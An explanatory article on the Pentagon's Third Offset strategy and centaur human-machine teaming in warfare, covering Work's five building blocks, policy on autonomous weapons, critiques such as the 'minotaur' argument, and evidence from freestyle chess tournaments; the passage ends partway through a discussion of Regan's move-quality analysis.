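# Centaur Warfighting and Human-Machine Teaming in the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy

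## What the Pentagon proposed in 2015

Centaur warfighting is combat by teams of people and machines in which the person leads. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a person who plays with a computer's help, after the half-man, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In 2015 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work put the idea at the center of the Third Offset strategy, an effort to regain a conventional military edge over China and Russia, chiefly through artificial intelligence and autonomy. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had launched the effort in November 2014, and Work developed most of its content over the next two years.

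An offset strategy is a plan for deterring a rival without matching the size of its forces. The United States adopted two during the Cold War. In a public talk transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work recounted that President Eisenhower asked his planners how many divisions NATO would need to deter the Soviet Union by conventional means. They told him 92, and he turned instead to small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. That threat lost its credibility in the 1970s, once the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, and the Pentagon pursued conventional weapons accurate enough to hit a single bridge, along with the sensors and command posts to aim them. Welby (2016), who led the Pentagon's long-range research planning, told a Senate committee that a successful offset devalues an opponent's existing advantages and makes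 it costly for him to respond. By 2015 Work judged that Russia and China were close to parity in guided weapons. Work's former aide Greg Grant explained to Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, why parity would put the United States at a disadvantage. A war over Taiwan would take place beside the Chinese mainland and an ocean away from most American forces, so China would have greater numbers, and the United States would no longer have better weapons to make up for them.

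Work presented his answer twice in late 2015. In an on-stage interview at the Reagan Library in California on 7 November, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he said the big idea was human-machine collaboration and combat teaming. He gave a fuller version on 14 December in a speech to the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank he had run before returning to the Pentagon (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*).

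Work's evidence for the proposal was modest. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, had spent the summer studying autonomy, and Work reported that every member thought artificial intelligence was at an inflection point but that they could not prove it. He also took confidence from three internal planning efforts that agreed with one another 70 to 75 percent of the time. Those efforts came from one department studying one problem, and they agreed about where to look. They did not test whether a person with a machine fights better than either alone, and Work did not claim that they did. He called the five components of his proposal a hypothesis, which the Pentagon would check through wargames, experiments and demonstrations before buying much. In December he guessed that this work would take $12 billion to $15 billion. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third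 Offset Strategy* (Sadler 2016) puts the request that followed at $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for human-machine teaming. The 2017 share was $3.6 billion, less than 1 percent of that year's defense budget.

### The five building blocks

Learning machines are first on the list. Work meant systems, mostly built on deep learning, that find patterns in masses of data or react faster than a person can. Deep learning trains layered networks of simple computing units on examples, while older software follows rules written by a programmer. As examples of pattern-finding, Work cited Russia's "little green men," soldiers without insignia whose movements he thought software could detect early, and a program at the government's mapping agency that sifts satellite data and directs human analysts to whatever deserves a closer look. His examples of speed were cyber defense, where a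 human operator can't keep up with a determined attack, and Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defense. Iron Dome's computer calculates where an incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the spot is empty ground, according to Work without waiting for a person. He also cited two projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help a jamming aircraft respond to an unfamiliar radar signal during the flight. Until then, crews had brought a recording of the signal back for engineers to study.

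The category is loose. Predicting where a rocket will fall requires ballistics, not learning from examples, so Iron Dome is good evidence that commanders will let a machine make fast, narrow decisions, but it isn't evidence about deep learning.

Work defined human-machine collaboration as letting a machine help people make better decisions faster, and he used chess as an example. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Work thought the bigger event came in 2005, when two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament against a field of grandmasters and supercomputers, though that tournament may not justify the importance he gave it. The "centaur" label came from Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, a trade-press report on the California interview. It quoted the analyst Paul Scharre, who had worked on robotics with Work, calling this side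 of the proposal "cognitive teaming" to distinguish it from crewed and uncrewed vehicles moving together.

Work's military example was the F-35 fighter, whose computer merges data from the aircraft's sensors and projects the result onto the pilot's helmet, giving a view in every direction. He treated the helmet and the chess tournament as examples of the same thing, passing over a difference between them. A chess player can reject a move the program proposes, but a pilot has a much harder time rejecting the computer's picture because the pilot's thinking starts from it.

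Work compared assisted human operations to a car that dings when the driver drifts out of the lane and beeps when the bumper nears a wall. For soldiers, the equivalents would be wearable electronics, displays in the line of sight, "combat apps" and perhaps exoskeletons. He also mentioned a DARPA project to automate enough of a cockpit that an aircraft could fly with a smaller crew. He was careful to say "assisted" rather than "enhanced." By September 2016 he was describing the block more broadly, as connecting every pilot, soldier, sailor and Marine to the command network, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016).

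Human-machine combat teaming concerns operations that people and uncrewed systems carry out together, whereas human-machine collaboration concerns decisions. In 2015 the Army's Apache attack helicopter already worked with the Gray Eagle drone, which gave the helicopter's crew a remote view, and the Navy was pairing its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Work next wanted to move from several operators for each drone to one mission commander for a whole swarm. After the California interview, he told reporters about an idea from Paul Kaminski, a Pentagon veteran of the 1970s offset. Kaminski thought an uncrewed fighter was a long way off, but he could already name six tasks that such an aircraft might perform on command, and he imagined a pilot assigning them to four uncrewed wingmen by turning knobs.

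The last block is network-enabled weapons, which share data with the rest of the force and keep working while an enemy tries to jam or hack them. Work said that every weapon would now have to withstand cyber attack, just as every major system in the Cold War had to withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. His example was the Small Diameter Bomb, an existing weapon that the Pentagon was modifying to work without GPS, the satellite signals that guide it. The need was clear in eastern Ukraine, where Russian units were jamming GPS and Ukrainian drones were crashing.

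### Seven missiles and a learning network

Work wanted all five blocks to run on one network. He liked to explain battle networks using the British air defenses of the Second World War, as he did in Brussels in the spring of 2016 in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*. Radar stations and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Underground command posts, connected to the airfields by telephone, interpreted the reports and gave orders. Spitfires, Hurricanes, antiaircraft guns and barrage balloons did the fighting. The Third Offset would put artificial intelligence and autonomy into each of these layers, and Work claimed that the resulting network would learn.

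He best illustrated the learning in the December speech, with an attack on a group of enemy warships. The attacker launches seven missiles, one of which climbs high and observes how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something missing from its library of known defenses, it immediately reports the observation over the network. A learning machine processes the report and suggests a response. The mission commander uses the suggestion to adjust the plan for the next salvo, then sends a command that changes the software in the missiles not yet launched. The next seven should then do better than the first seven.

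This example uses three of the five blocks: the weapons, the learning machine, and the collaboration between that machine and the commander. Nobody steers the missiles in flight. Between salvos, the commander judges a change that software has already worked out. The scheme also depends on the high missile being able to send its message. Work had told the same audience that American forces would have to fight under intense cyber and electronic attack, and he admitted there was a lot of skepticism inside the department about whether anyone could protect such a network. He replied that smart design and defenses that learn would make it possible, and that it was in any case a requirement. The fact that the network must be protected doesn't show that it can be.

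Because so much of the proposal depended on speed, Work needed a reason to keep people in the design, and he gave a technical one and a political one. Automated systems run on algorithms built from old data, he said in California, and a thinking enemy keeps changing his strategy. In December he offered what he called the hypothesis that authoritarian governments, which see their own people as the weak link, would drift toward total automation, as the Soviet Union had when it planned its own network for finding and striking targets. He quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, on a fully robotic unit that could conduct operations independently. Work expected Americans who had grown up with technology in a democracy to beat people who had grown up with the same technology under an authoritarian regime.

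One Soviet plan and one Russian forecast are thin support for such a large claim, and they include nothing specific about China, which Work regarded as the more enduring challenge. When a reporter asked whether the advantage in people would last, Work claimed only a marked lead at the start.

### Who decides to fire

In these talks, Work repeated the rule that people decide on the use of lethal force. In Brussels he added, "period. End of story." Each time, he also made an exception for defense against attacks too fast for human reactions. How far the rule fits the five blocks depends on what "decide" means.

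Military writers classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target and firing on it. With a person *in* the loop, nothing fires until someone approves that engagement, as when the mission commander orders each salvo of seven missiles. With a person *on* the loop, the system fires unaided while someone watches and can stop it. Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles for defending ships, has had an automatic setting since 1986. Work defended it at Brookings by arguing that no crew could sort out by hand sixty missiles arriving at two or three times the speed of sound. With a person *out of* the loop, no one takes part once the system is active. Kaminski's wingmen could come close to that. One of the tasks Work listed to Breaking Defense and other reporters was to scan a sector of sky and launch if no signal came back identifying the other aircraft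 as friendly. If the pilot's role ends after turning the knob, the pilot is out of the loop for that shot.

US policy instead classifies weapons by who or what selects the target. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Aegis in its automatic setting meets this definition even with sailors watching, so a weapon can be autonomous and still have a person on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A Small Diameter Bomb that an aircrew releases against a target it chose is semi-autonomous, even without GPS, because losing the satellite signal changes how the bomb navigates but not who selected the target.

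The difference between "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" matters for the weapons block, and Work did not use the terms consistently. In California he said "autonomous." In December he said "semi-autonomous" when he listed the item and "autonomous" a few minutes later when he summed up the list. *3rd Offset Strategy 101* (Lange, 2016), a plain-language explainer from the Pentagon's own media service, used neither word and treated the block as a matter of cyber security. On 28 October 2016 Work spoke at another Washington think tank. Reports of that talk by the trade outlet C4ISRNET and in European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* (2016), a repost of the department's news story, both have him adding high-speed weapons such as lasers, electromagnetic rail guns and hypersonic missiles.

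| Date | Source | Wording of the weapons block |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2015 | U.S. Department of Defense | "autonomous weapons" |
| 14 December 2015, in the list | Work | "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" |
| 14 December 2015, in the summary | Work | "autonomous weapons" |
| 31 March 2016 | Lange | "Network-Enabled, Cyber-Hardened Weapons" |
| 21 September 2016 | *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* | "Networked-enabled autonomous weapons" |
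| 28 October 2016 (reporter's paraphrase) | European-Security | "network-enabled autonomous weapons and high-speed weapons" |
| 5 December 2016 | Brookings | "better autonomous weapons" |

Work gave no reason for using or dropping the prefix "semi-," and it may have been just loose speech, but officers picked it up. In October 2016, the same month Work was talking about autonomous and high-speed weapons, Sadler, a Navy captain, still wrote "semi-autonomous" in the military's own journal, citing the December speech.

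An answer Work gave at Brookings that December best shows what he had in mind. He recalled an American air group commander in 1944 who sent his pilots after the Japanese fleet with orders to attack a carrier if they could find one, and otherwise a battleship, a heavy cruiser, a destroyer or an auxiliary, in that order. Work said an autonomous machine could take exactly the same orders, and that a human would be in control because a human "designates the targets" and sets the priorities. But the commander chose only types of ship and left the pilots to find and attack one. A machine in their place would select its own target, which would make it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If a list of ship types counts as a target group that the operator has selected, though, the same machine would be semi-autonomous. Either way, the mission fits Work's rule about lethal force only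 if a person can make the decision before launch, about a type of ship rather than a particular one.

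## The theory: why a pair might beat a human or a machine alone

The Third Offset strategy assumed that people and machines are good at different things, so a team of both should beat either one alone. Engineers had used versions of this idea for more than sixty years when Work gave his speeches. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts led a study of air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines do better, such as reacting quickly and performing routine tasks. A designer could give each task to whichever did it better, though the list needed revising whenever the machines improved.

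In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis," which Adam Elkus quoted at length in *Man, the Machine, and War*, a War on the Rocks commentary on Work's strategy. People would "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria" and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. One of Licklider's examples was planning a battle on a slow computer. He expected the partnership to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. That was the relevant comparison in 1960, because no computer could plan a battle unaided. Work's claim is harder to satisfy because his team must also outperform a machine working alone.

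"Ironies of Automation," a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described a problem with such partnerships. Andrew Massie, a British pilot on exchange with the US Air Force, restated it for the Third Offset in *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016). Massie wrote that a person expected to override a system needs all the skill and awareness the job would take without the machine. But someone who mostly watches gets little practice. Massie added that automation meant to reduce staffing may reduce it less than expected.

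Elkus thought that American strategists had pursued some form of "centaur" work since the First World War. Modern battles depend on a few fallible people running complicated systems that leave little room for error, and he ruled out full automation because of the problems Bainbridge had described. He doubted that good teams would be easy to build, because the machine would need some representation of how soldiers already work, and the soldiers would have to learn how the machine reaches its answers. In early 2014, before he returned to the Pentagon, Work published a paper on preparing for war in a robotic age with Shawn Brimley, a colleague at the Center for a New American Security.

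### Scharre's three roles

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, developed the military version of the idea most fully. In March 2015, eight months before Work presented his plan in California, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) described machine intelligence as "brittle," meaning that a program can outperform people at a narrow task but fail badly in situations its designers didn't plan for. People are slower but adapt better, so Scharre concluded that the best system would combine the two, as centaur chess did.

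Scharre made an exception, though, for major advances in computers that work like human brains, "such as neural networks." Neural networks are the basis of deep learning, which Work put at the top of his list of five building blocks. The case for keeping a person on the team therefore depended on limited progress in a technology the Pentagon was about to invest in.

A year later Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that "humans vs. machines is a false choice." One of his examples of what people contribute was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov had orders to report an attack to higher headquarters, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected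 off clouds as launches. Scharre admitted that nobody knows what headquarters would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. It is more certain, as he said, that an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done what it was programmed to do.

Scharre then separated three jobs a person does when a weapon selects and engages a target. As the *essential operator*, the person does something the weapon needs to hit its target accurately. As the *moral agent*, the person judges whether the attack is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As the *fail-safe*, the person can alter or stop the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

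One incident from the Kosovo war shows a single person filling all three roles. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E fighters went after a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a bomb that its weapons officer steered by remote control, watching through an infrared sensor in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The officer was the essential operator because the bomb needed steering, the moral agent because he decided a church was not worth hitting, and the fail-safe because he could still change the bomb's course.

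Later weapons can separate the jobs of operating the weapon, judging the attack and calling it off. A bomb that guides itself no longer needs an essential operator, but that doesn't settle whether a person should still do the other two jobs. A more accurate machine can replace the operator, but it is much less clear that accuracy can make up for a missing moral agent.

Scharre recommended the centaur, but his only evidence that a team outperforms both of its members was chess, and he qualified it in a footnote. When players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, he wrote, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of longer time limits as computers improved, until people added no value in chess however long they had. He compared fast chess to automatic missile defenses, where people can't keep up either.

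### When two heads are better than one

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a team needs to outperform either member alone. Suppose a person and a machine must each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft on the radar is hostile. The person is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent. Their errors are independent, meaning that the machine is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. The team gives the shared answer when the two agree, but somebody has to choose between their answers when they disagree.

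| Out of 1,000 decisions | Machine right 85% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 760 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Only the machine right | 170 | 190 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 40 |
| Share of disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the machine | about 59% | about 83% |
| Best possible team score | 97% | 99% |

With the weaker machine, the person's and the machine's answers differ in 290 cases, or 29 percent of the time. The team starts with the 680 answers that both got right, so to beat the machine's 850 it needs more than 170 of the 290 disputed cases, which is the 59 percent. A person who always sides with the machine gets exactly 170 and adds nothing. Deciding by coin toss gives a team score of 82.5 percent, and always going with the person's own answer gives 80 percent.

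The team can therefore win only if the person has a way to recognize the particular cases where the machine is wrong. Petrov judged that the alarm was probably false because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the warning system did not take into account. General confidence in their own judgment isn't enough, because the person is right in only 41 percent of disagreements.

A 95 percent machine is harder to improve on. The best possible team would still beat it, but by four points instead of twelve, and the team would have to settle 83 percent of disagreements correctly just to match the machine. So a pair that beats both its members one year can fall behind the machine a few years later if the machine improves and the person's skill stays the same.

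Assuming independent errors overstates the team's advantage. A pilot whose helmet shows a picture assembled by the aircraft's computer will tend to make the computer's mistakes. In the extreme case, the person is wrong every time the machine is wrong and on some other occasions too. A person who is right 80 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time would then disagree in 50 cases out of 1,000. The machine would be right in all 50, so no method of choosing between their answers could make the team more accurate than the machine. A useful partner therefore has to be competent and also draw on different information or reason about it differently.

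The best argument for the fail-safe is that counting right answers ignores how bad each mistake is. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting an enemy escape. A person whose only job is to veto the machine's shots would break even if just one veto in eleven were correct, since saving one friendly aircraft would make up for letting ten enemies escape. Scharre had this kind of worry about autonomous weapons, fearing a rare failure that would repeat until the ammunition ran out. But a wrong veto can also be the worse mistake, as when a ship is under missile attack and could be lost because of it.

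### Where the machine can be trusted

The machine's accuracy is fixed in the calculation, but in practice it depends on where the machine is working. Massie based his criticism of Work's plan on this point. He complained that the five building blocks "merely describe a spectrum" from machines that think to machines that think and act. The list distinguished mental work from physical work but did not help planners decide how far to trust a machine with a given task.

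Massie proposed a chart with two axes, one running from mental to manual tasks, as in Work's list, and the other from repetitive tasks in a stable environment to unique tasks in a changing one. An airliner's autopilot is at the repetitive end, where the outcome is fairly certain and a pilot can just monitor. Close to an enemy, the outcome is uncertain because the enemy reacts, so Massie expected people to supervise closely or steer by remote control. He placed the strategy's building blocks on the chart and concluded that learning systems, human-machine collaboration and assisted operations offered quick gains. He thought combat teaming and autonomous weapons had more to offer but carried the greatest military risk.

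The chart is useful, though an enemy doesn't always make a task unpredictable. Massie's own example of justified trust in wartime was a Patriot missile battery defending a cleared zone where anything that moved was a target. The decision is simple as long as the zone really is clear. Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and Scharre used those cases to argue for a human fail-safe.

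For Massie, autonomy meant delegating a decision, much as a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and lets him choose the method. He contrasted military attack dogs, which go where their handlers send them, with explosives-sniffing dogs, which lead their handlers. He thought some machines would be like the sniffer dogs, and officers would have to be ready to follow as well as lead.

### Would authoritarian states automate everything?

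Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments would drift toward total automation because they distrust their own people, and that they would then fight worse than democracies that kept their people in the team.

A ruler's distrust of his officers could make him more or less willing to use autonomous weapons. Software doesn't defect or lose its nerve, and a nervous regime might prefer it to an officer like Petrov, who had orders to report the apparent attack and didn't. But a weapon that picks its own targets also takes some control away from the ruler, and one who won't let his colonels make decisions may not want to let a machine make them either. The Soviet Union, for example, kept a man between its satellites and its high command.

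Massie wrote that giving dispersed U.S. units the authority they would need was "antithetical to our current practice," because senior headquarters had for years kept most decisions about lethal force to themselves. He still thought the Western tradition of trusting junior officers might be an advantage over the most likely great-power rival, though for a different reason than Work gave. Massie expected armies that trust their people to be better at trusting machines, so by his argument a democracy could end up with more autonomous weapons than its rivals.

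The second part of the hypothesis depends on the calculation above, because full automation is a mistake only while teams beat machines working alone. If machines improve until a person's corrections do more harm than good, a regime that automated out of distrust for its people would have reached the better arrangement first. An authoritarian state could also copy the centaur. Elkus pointed out that much of the relevant technology came from commercial work in artificial intelligence, in which the United States no longer had anything like a monopoly. Work's argument does not explain why a government that uses such technology in its economy would refuse to pair it with soldiers.

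### The minotaur

Work and Scharre assumed that people would lead human-machine teams. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke disputed this in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), published in the US Army War College's journal. They used "minotaur", after the creature of Greek myth with a bull's head on a man's body, for a team in which the machine does the thinking and directs people who do the physical work.

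Their argument starts from the uneven progress of AI and robotics. Tasks that children and animals do without thinking, like recognizing objects in a cluttered room or picking them up, proved harder for machines than reasoning, which early researchers had expected to be the hard part. Their summary is that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies." If software can replace a planner sooner than a robot can replace a laborer, planning is the job that machines will take over.

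Sparrow and Henschke found that software already directs people in some civilian jobs. In Amazon's warehouses, software stores each item wherever it will take the least time to collect, so workers couldn't find anything without the handheld devices that tell them where to go. Logistics software assigns long-haul truckers their loads and routes, and sensors report their speed and driving. Humans still drive the trucks because machines can't yet do it well enough.

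Sparrow and Henschke thought the military had overlooked this because its successful robots fly. An aircraft has few obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up. On land, a robot has to cope with mud, rubble and snow, and only people can haul and load artillery or clear a building. At sea, people load the weapons and maintain the engines. But they thought existing or near-future software could choose routes and rank targets. Scharre had argued that machines struggle with the judgments that the laws of war require. Sparrow and Henschke replied that the setting often makes these judgments easy, since every tank or submarine in a particular battle may be a lawful target.

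They also described a gun crew that loads and fires at targets chosen by a computer, and an infantry squad whose headsets identify threats. The headset software may begin as an adviser, but people tend to defer to a system that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. The software may also have information from drones and satellites that the soldier can't see, so ignoring it could endanger the rest of the squad. Over time, soldiers would come to treat its advice as orders. As the pace of battle rose, armies that kept people in charge would lose to armies that didn't.

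By this reasoning, some systems called centaurs may already be minotaurs. Scharre held up C-RAM, an automated gun defense against rockets and mortars, as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspected it was a minotaur because its operator may rarely contradict the computer. In the calculation above, if the operator never contradicts the machine, the team is exactly as accurate as the machine alone.

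They also made a moral case for machine command. If it prevents friendly fire and gets fewer soldiers killed, commanders may owe it to their troops, and a country fighting for a just cause has reason to want the stronger army. They considered Immanuel Kant's objection that people should never be treated as mere tools, and a related worry that a machine's power over people is arbitrary because it can't give and answer reasons. They found both objections hard to press, since human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes. They still felt that something is wrong with giving a machine that authority, and they did not claim to have resolved the conflict.

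The argument is weaker for warfare than for civilian work, because a warehouse has no enemy in it. Massie had made this point seven years earlier when he contrasted the shop floor with the battlefield, and it suggests that minotaurs will come to supply depots well before they come to infantry squads. Sparrow and Henschke admitted that an artificial general is not yet feasible, because military simulations don't represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough to train one. They also accepted that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad that takes orders from software is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the software, the larger unit is a centaur.

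A minotaur, a team in which the machine gives the orders, can still beat both a person and a machine working alone, because the person does the physical work. Sparrow and Henschke reject the assumption that whoever improves the team must also command it.

### Scharre's reply

Scharre and Sparrow discussed the article on a podcast in June 2023, transcribed in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023). Scharre praised it and called the image "kind of creepy." He conceded that machines were now so good at chess that a human partner "just gets in the way," and cited Garry Kasparov's suggestion that people become shepherds, who choose the right program for a job and then leave it to work. This was quite a retreat from 2016, when Scharre had written that the best chess players in the world were human-machine teams, though he had anticipated the change in a footnote. He did not concede that the same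 was true of war, because an enemy has many more ways to cause trouble than a chess opponent.

Scharre then asked which tasks people should keep even if machines could do them better. He was willing to let either a person or a machine drive a car, whichever was safer, but he viewed decisions about the use of force differently because they are the essence of the military profession. He also insisted that societies choose how to use a technology, as the United States and China had with facial recognition. Armies were in any case adopting artificial intelligence slowly, and he estimated that it made up about 1 percent of the defense budget.

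Most of this is an argument for keeping a human as moral agent, and it has little to do with whether a team wins more battles. Scharre acknowledged the tension, observing that a country that fights badly can lose everything. Sparrow and Henschke had already argued that competition would wear down this kind of restraint. Sparrow still set one limit, that no country should start a war on a machine's decision.

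Sparrow also extended Bainbridge's problem to command, arguing that if machines take it over, human generals will lose the skills they would need to take it back. Yet when he asked people who predicted that machines would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said they would. Their reluctance suggests that they wanted a fail-safe, though it doesn't prove them wrong about the machines.

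A human operator needs time and information to act as a fail-safe. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that asks Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that autonomy is most attractive when decisions are rushed or communications have failed. It argues that operators also defer to the machine most under those conditions, and that the software's weaknesses are most dangerous then.

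### The burden on the person

Keeping a person as the moral agent may also harm that person. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, thought that some soldiers would feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon did, while many other writers expected such weapons to spare soldiers the guilt of killing or make them indifferent to it. He warned of moral injury, the lasting damage that follows when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs.

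Alexander borrowed part of his reasoning from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and the tool they use form a larger actor. A Marine can't steer a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for where it lands, and a company commander feels responsible for Marines who act on their own. Alexander also drew on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Others rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, yet we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon that kills civilians could be in the same position.

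Studies of bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan add some support, though they show attachment to a machine rather than guilt over its actions. Soldiers named their robots, held something like funerals for them and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them.

The closest evidence comes from drone crews, who fight from thousands of miles away. One study that Alexander cited found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. So distance doesn't protect people as well as many assumed. But drone crews choose their targets and watch the strike, while the operator of an autonomous weapon might do neither. Alexander called his argument a theoretical exploration, and nobody can test it properly until enough people have served with such weapons.

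## What the chess tournaments showed

Work's main evidence that a person and a machine together beat either one alone came from chess tournaments that let players use computers. Garry Kasparov came up with the idea and, a year after losing to Deep Blue, tried it in a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. As Kasparov described in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, each player had a PC running the chess program of his choice, with a database of several million past games. The computers caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy, although they had little time to consult the machines.

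A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match. With computers in León they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Nobody entered a computer on its own, so León couldn't show whether a team beats a machine. The two matches total only ten games, but they offer some evidence against Work's expectation that Americans would make better use of machines than their rivals, because the better player's lead disappeared once both men had the same help.

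### Two amateurs with three computers

From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments on Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase. Grandmasters, amateurs and computers could enter alone or in any combination. About 50 teams from twenty countries played in the qualifier for the first tournament, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). In the main event each side had 60 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move.

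Machines playing without people did badly. Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, the more powerful of which had some human help, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only unaided machine among the eight, a server called Dieb Fritz, lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. In one of their games, the server pushed two pawns to squares where they blocked its own bishop, and Kosyrev traded pieces until that bishop was a serious handicap. ChessBase's commentator thought only a person could have planned so far ahead.

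The remaining team called itself ZackS, and spectators assumed that a grandmaster was behind it, with some guessing Kasparov. It won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, while some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player 1,000 points below his opponent should score about one point in 300 games. The pair won $10,000 of a total prize fund of roughly $20,000, the figure Work mentioned.

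Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually ran a different chess program, or engine, on each of their three ordinary computers. They narrowed each choice to about three candidate moves, taken from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each man then explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they compared the engines' evaluations. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they knew how to get around the horizon effect, in which a program stops calculating just before an important event.

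The third game of the final shows what they added to the engines' analysis. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of earlier games on the server and found a strong 16th move in a recent correspondence game. When Dobrov slowed to two or three minutes a move, they inferred he hadn't prepared for the line. At move 23 almost every engine recommended a small pawn move, but they moved their queen, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen to advance his center pawns. They won, though one win doesn't prove the engines' move was worse.

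Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse process. The hardware comparison supports this, since Hydra had far more computing power than the winners' three home PCs. But the winners' process included two people, several different programs and a lot of preparation, and one tournament isn't enough to separate their effects. Success also didn't carry over reliably from one event to the next. ChessBase reported that no earlier champion, including two-time winner Vas Rajlich, reached the final of the eighth tournament.

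### "Always," then 70 percent

Work made stronger claims than Kasparov did. In a speech on 8 April 2015, Work credited the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* with the finding that a person and a machine together "always" beat either one alone (Pellerin, 2015). *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, the Pentagon's write-up of the speech, called the game "three-play chess," evidently a mishearing of "freestyle."

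In London in September, Defense News quoted Work as saying that "in 70 percent of the time" the human-machine pair would routinely beat people and routinely beat machines alone. Neither he nor the article gave a source for the figure, and it does not appear in ChessBase's accounts of the 2005 tournament. Its origin and what it measured remain unclear. If Work meant that teams take 70 percent of the points against unaided computers, that corresponds to a rating lead of about 150 points, which is substantial but well short of "always." The last PAL tournament had ended seven years before he spoke.

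### What the moves show

Cowen had seen evidence from more than one tournament. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had been comparing freestyle teams with unaided computers since 2010, and he noted that Cowen saw similar rankings while writing the book. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) gives a fuller version of the comparison, based on the quality of the moves and not on who won. Regan used Stockfish 4, a leading engine that had just come out, to analyze 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each. Of these, 850 came from the PAL tournaments, and the others included unaided computers, correspondence players and the grandmasters at León.

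Regan measured quality in three ways:

- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's choice.
- Raw error is the average amount a player's moves lost, in Stockfish's judgment, measured in units of roughly a pawn.
- Scaled error adjusts that figure for how far ahead or behind the player was, because people and programs both make larger errors in lopsided positions.

Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less time than the players had. Regan replied that a net can still compare how many particles are in two bodies of water, even if most of them slip through.

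His fairest comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. On move-matching, freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places, 42 of the top 50 and 8 of the top 10. On both measures of error, they took slightly less than half.

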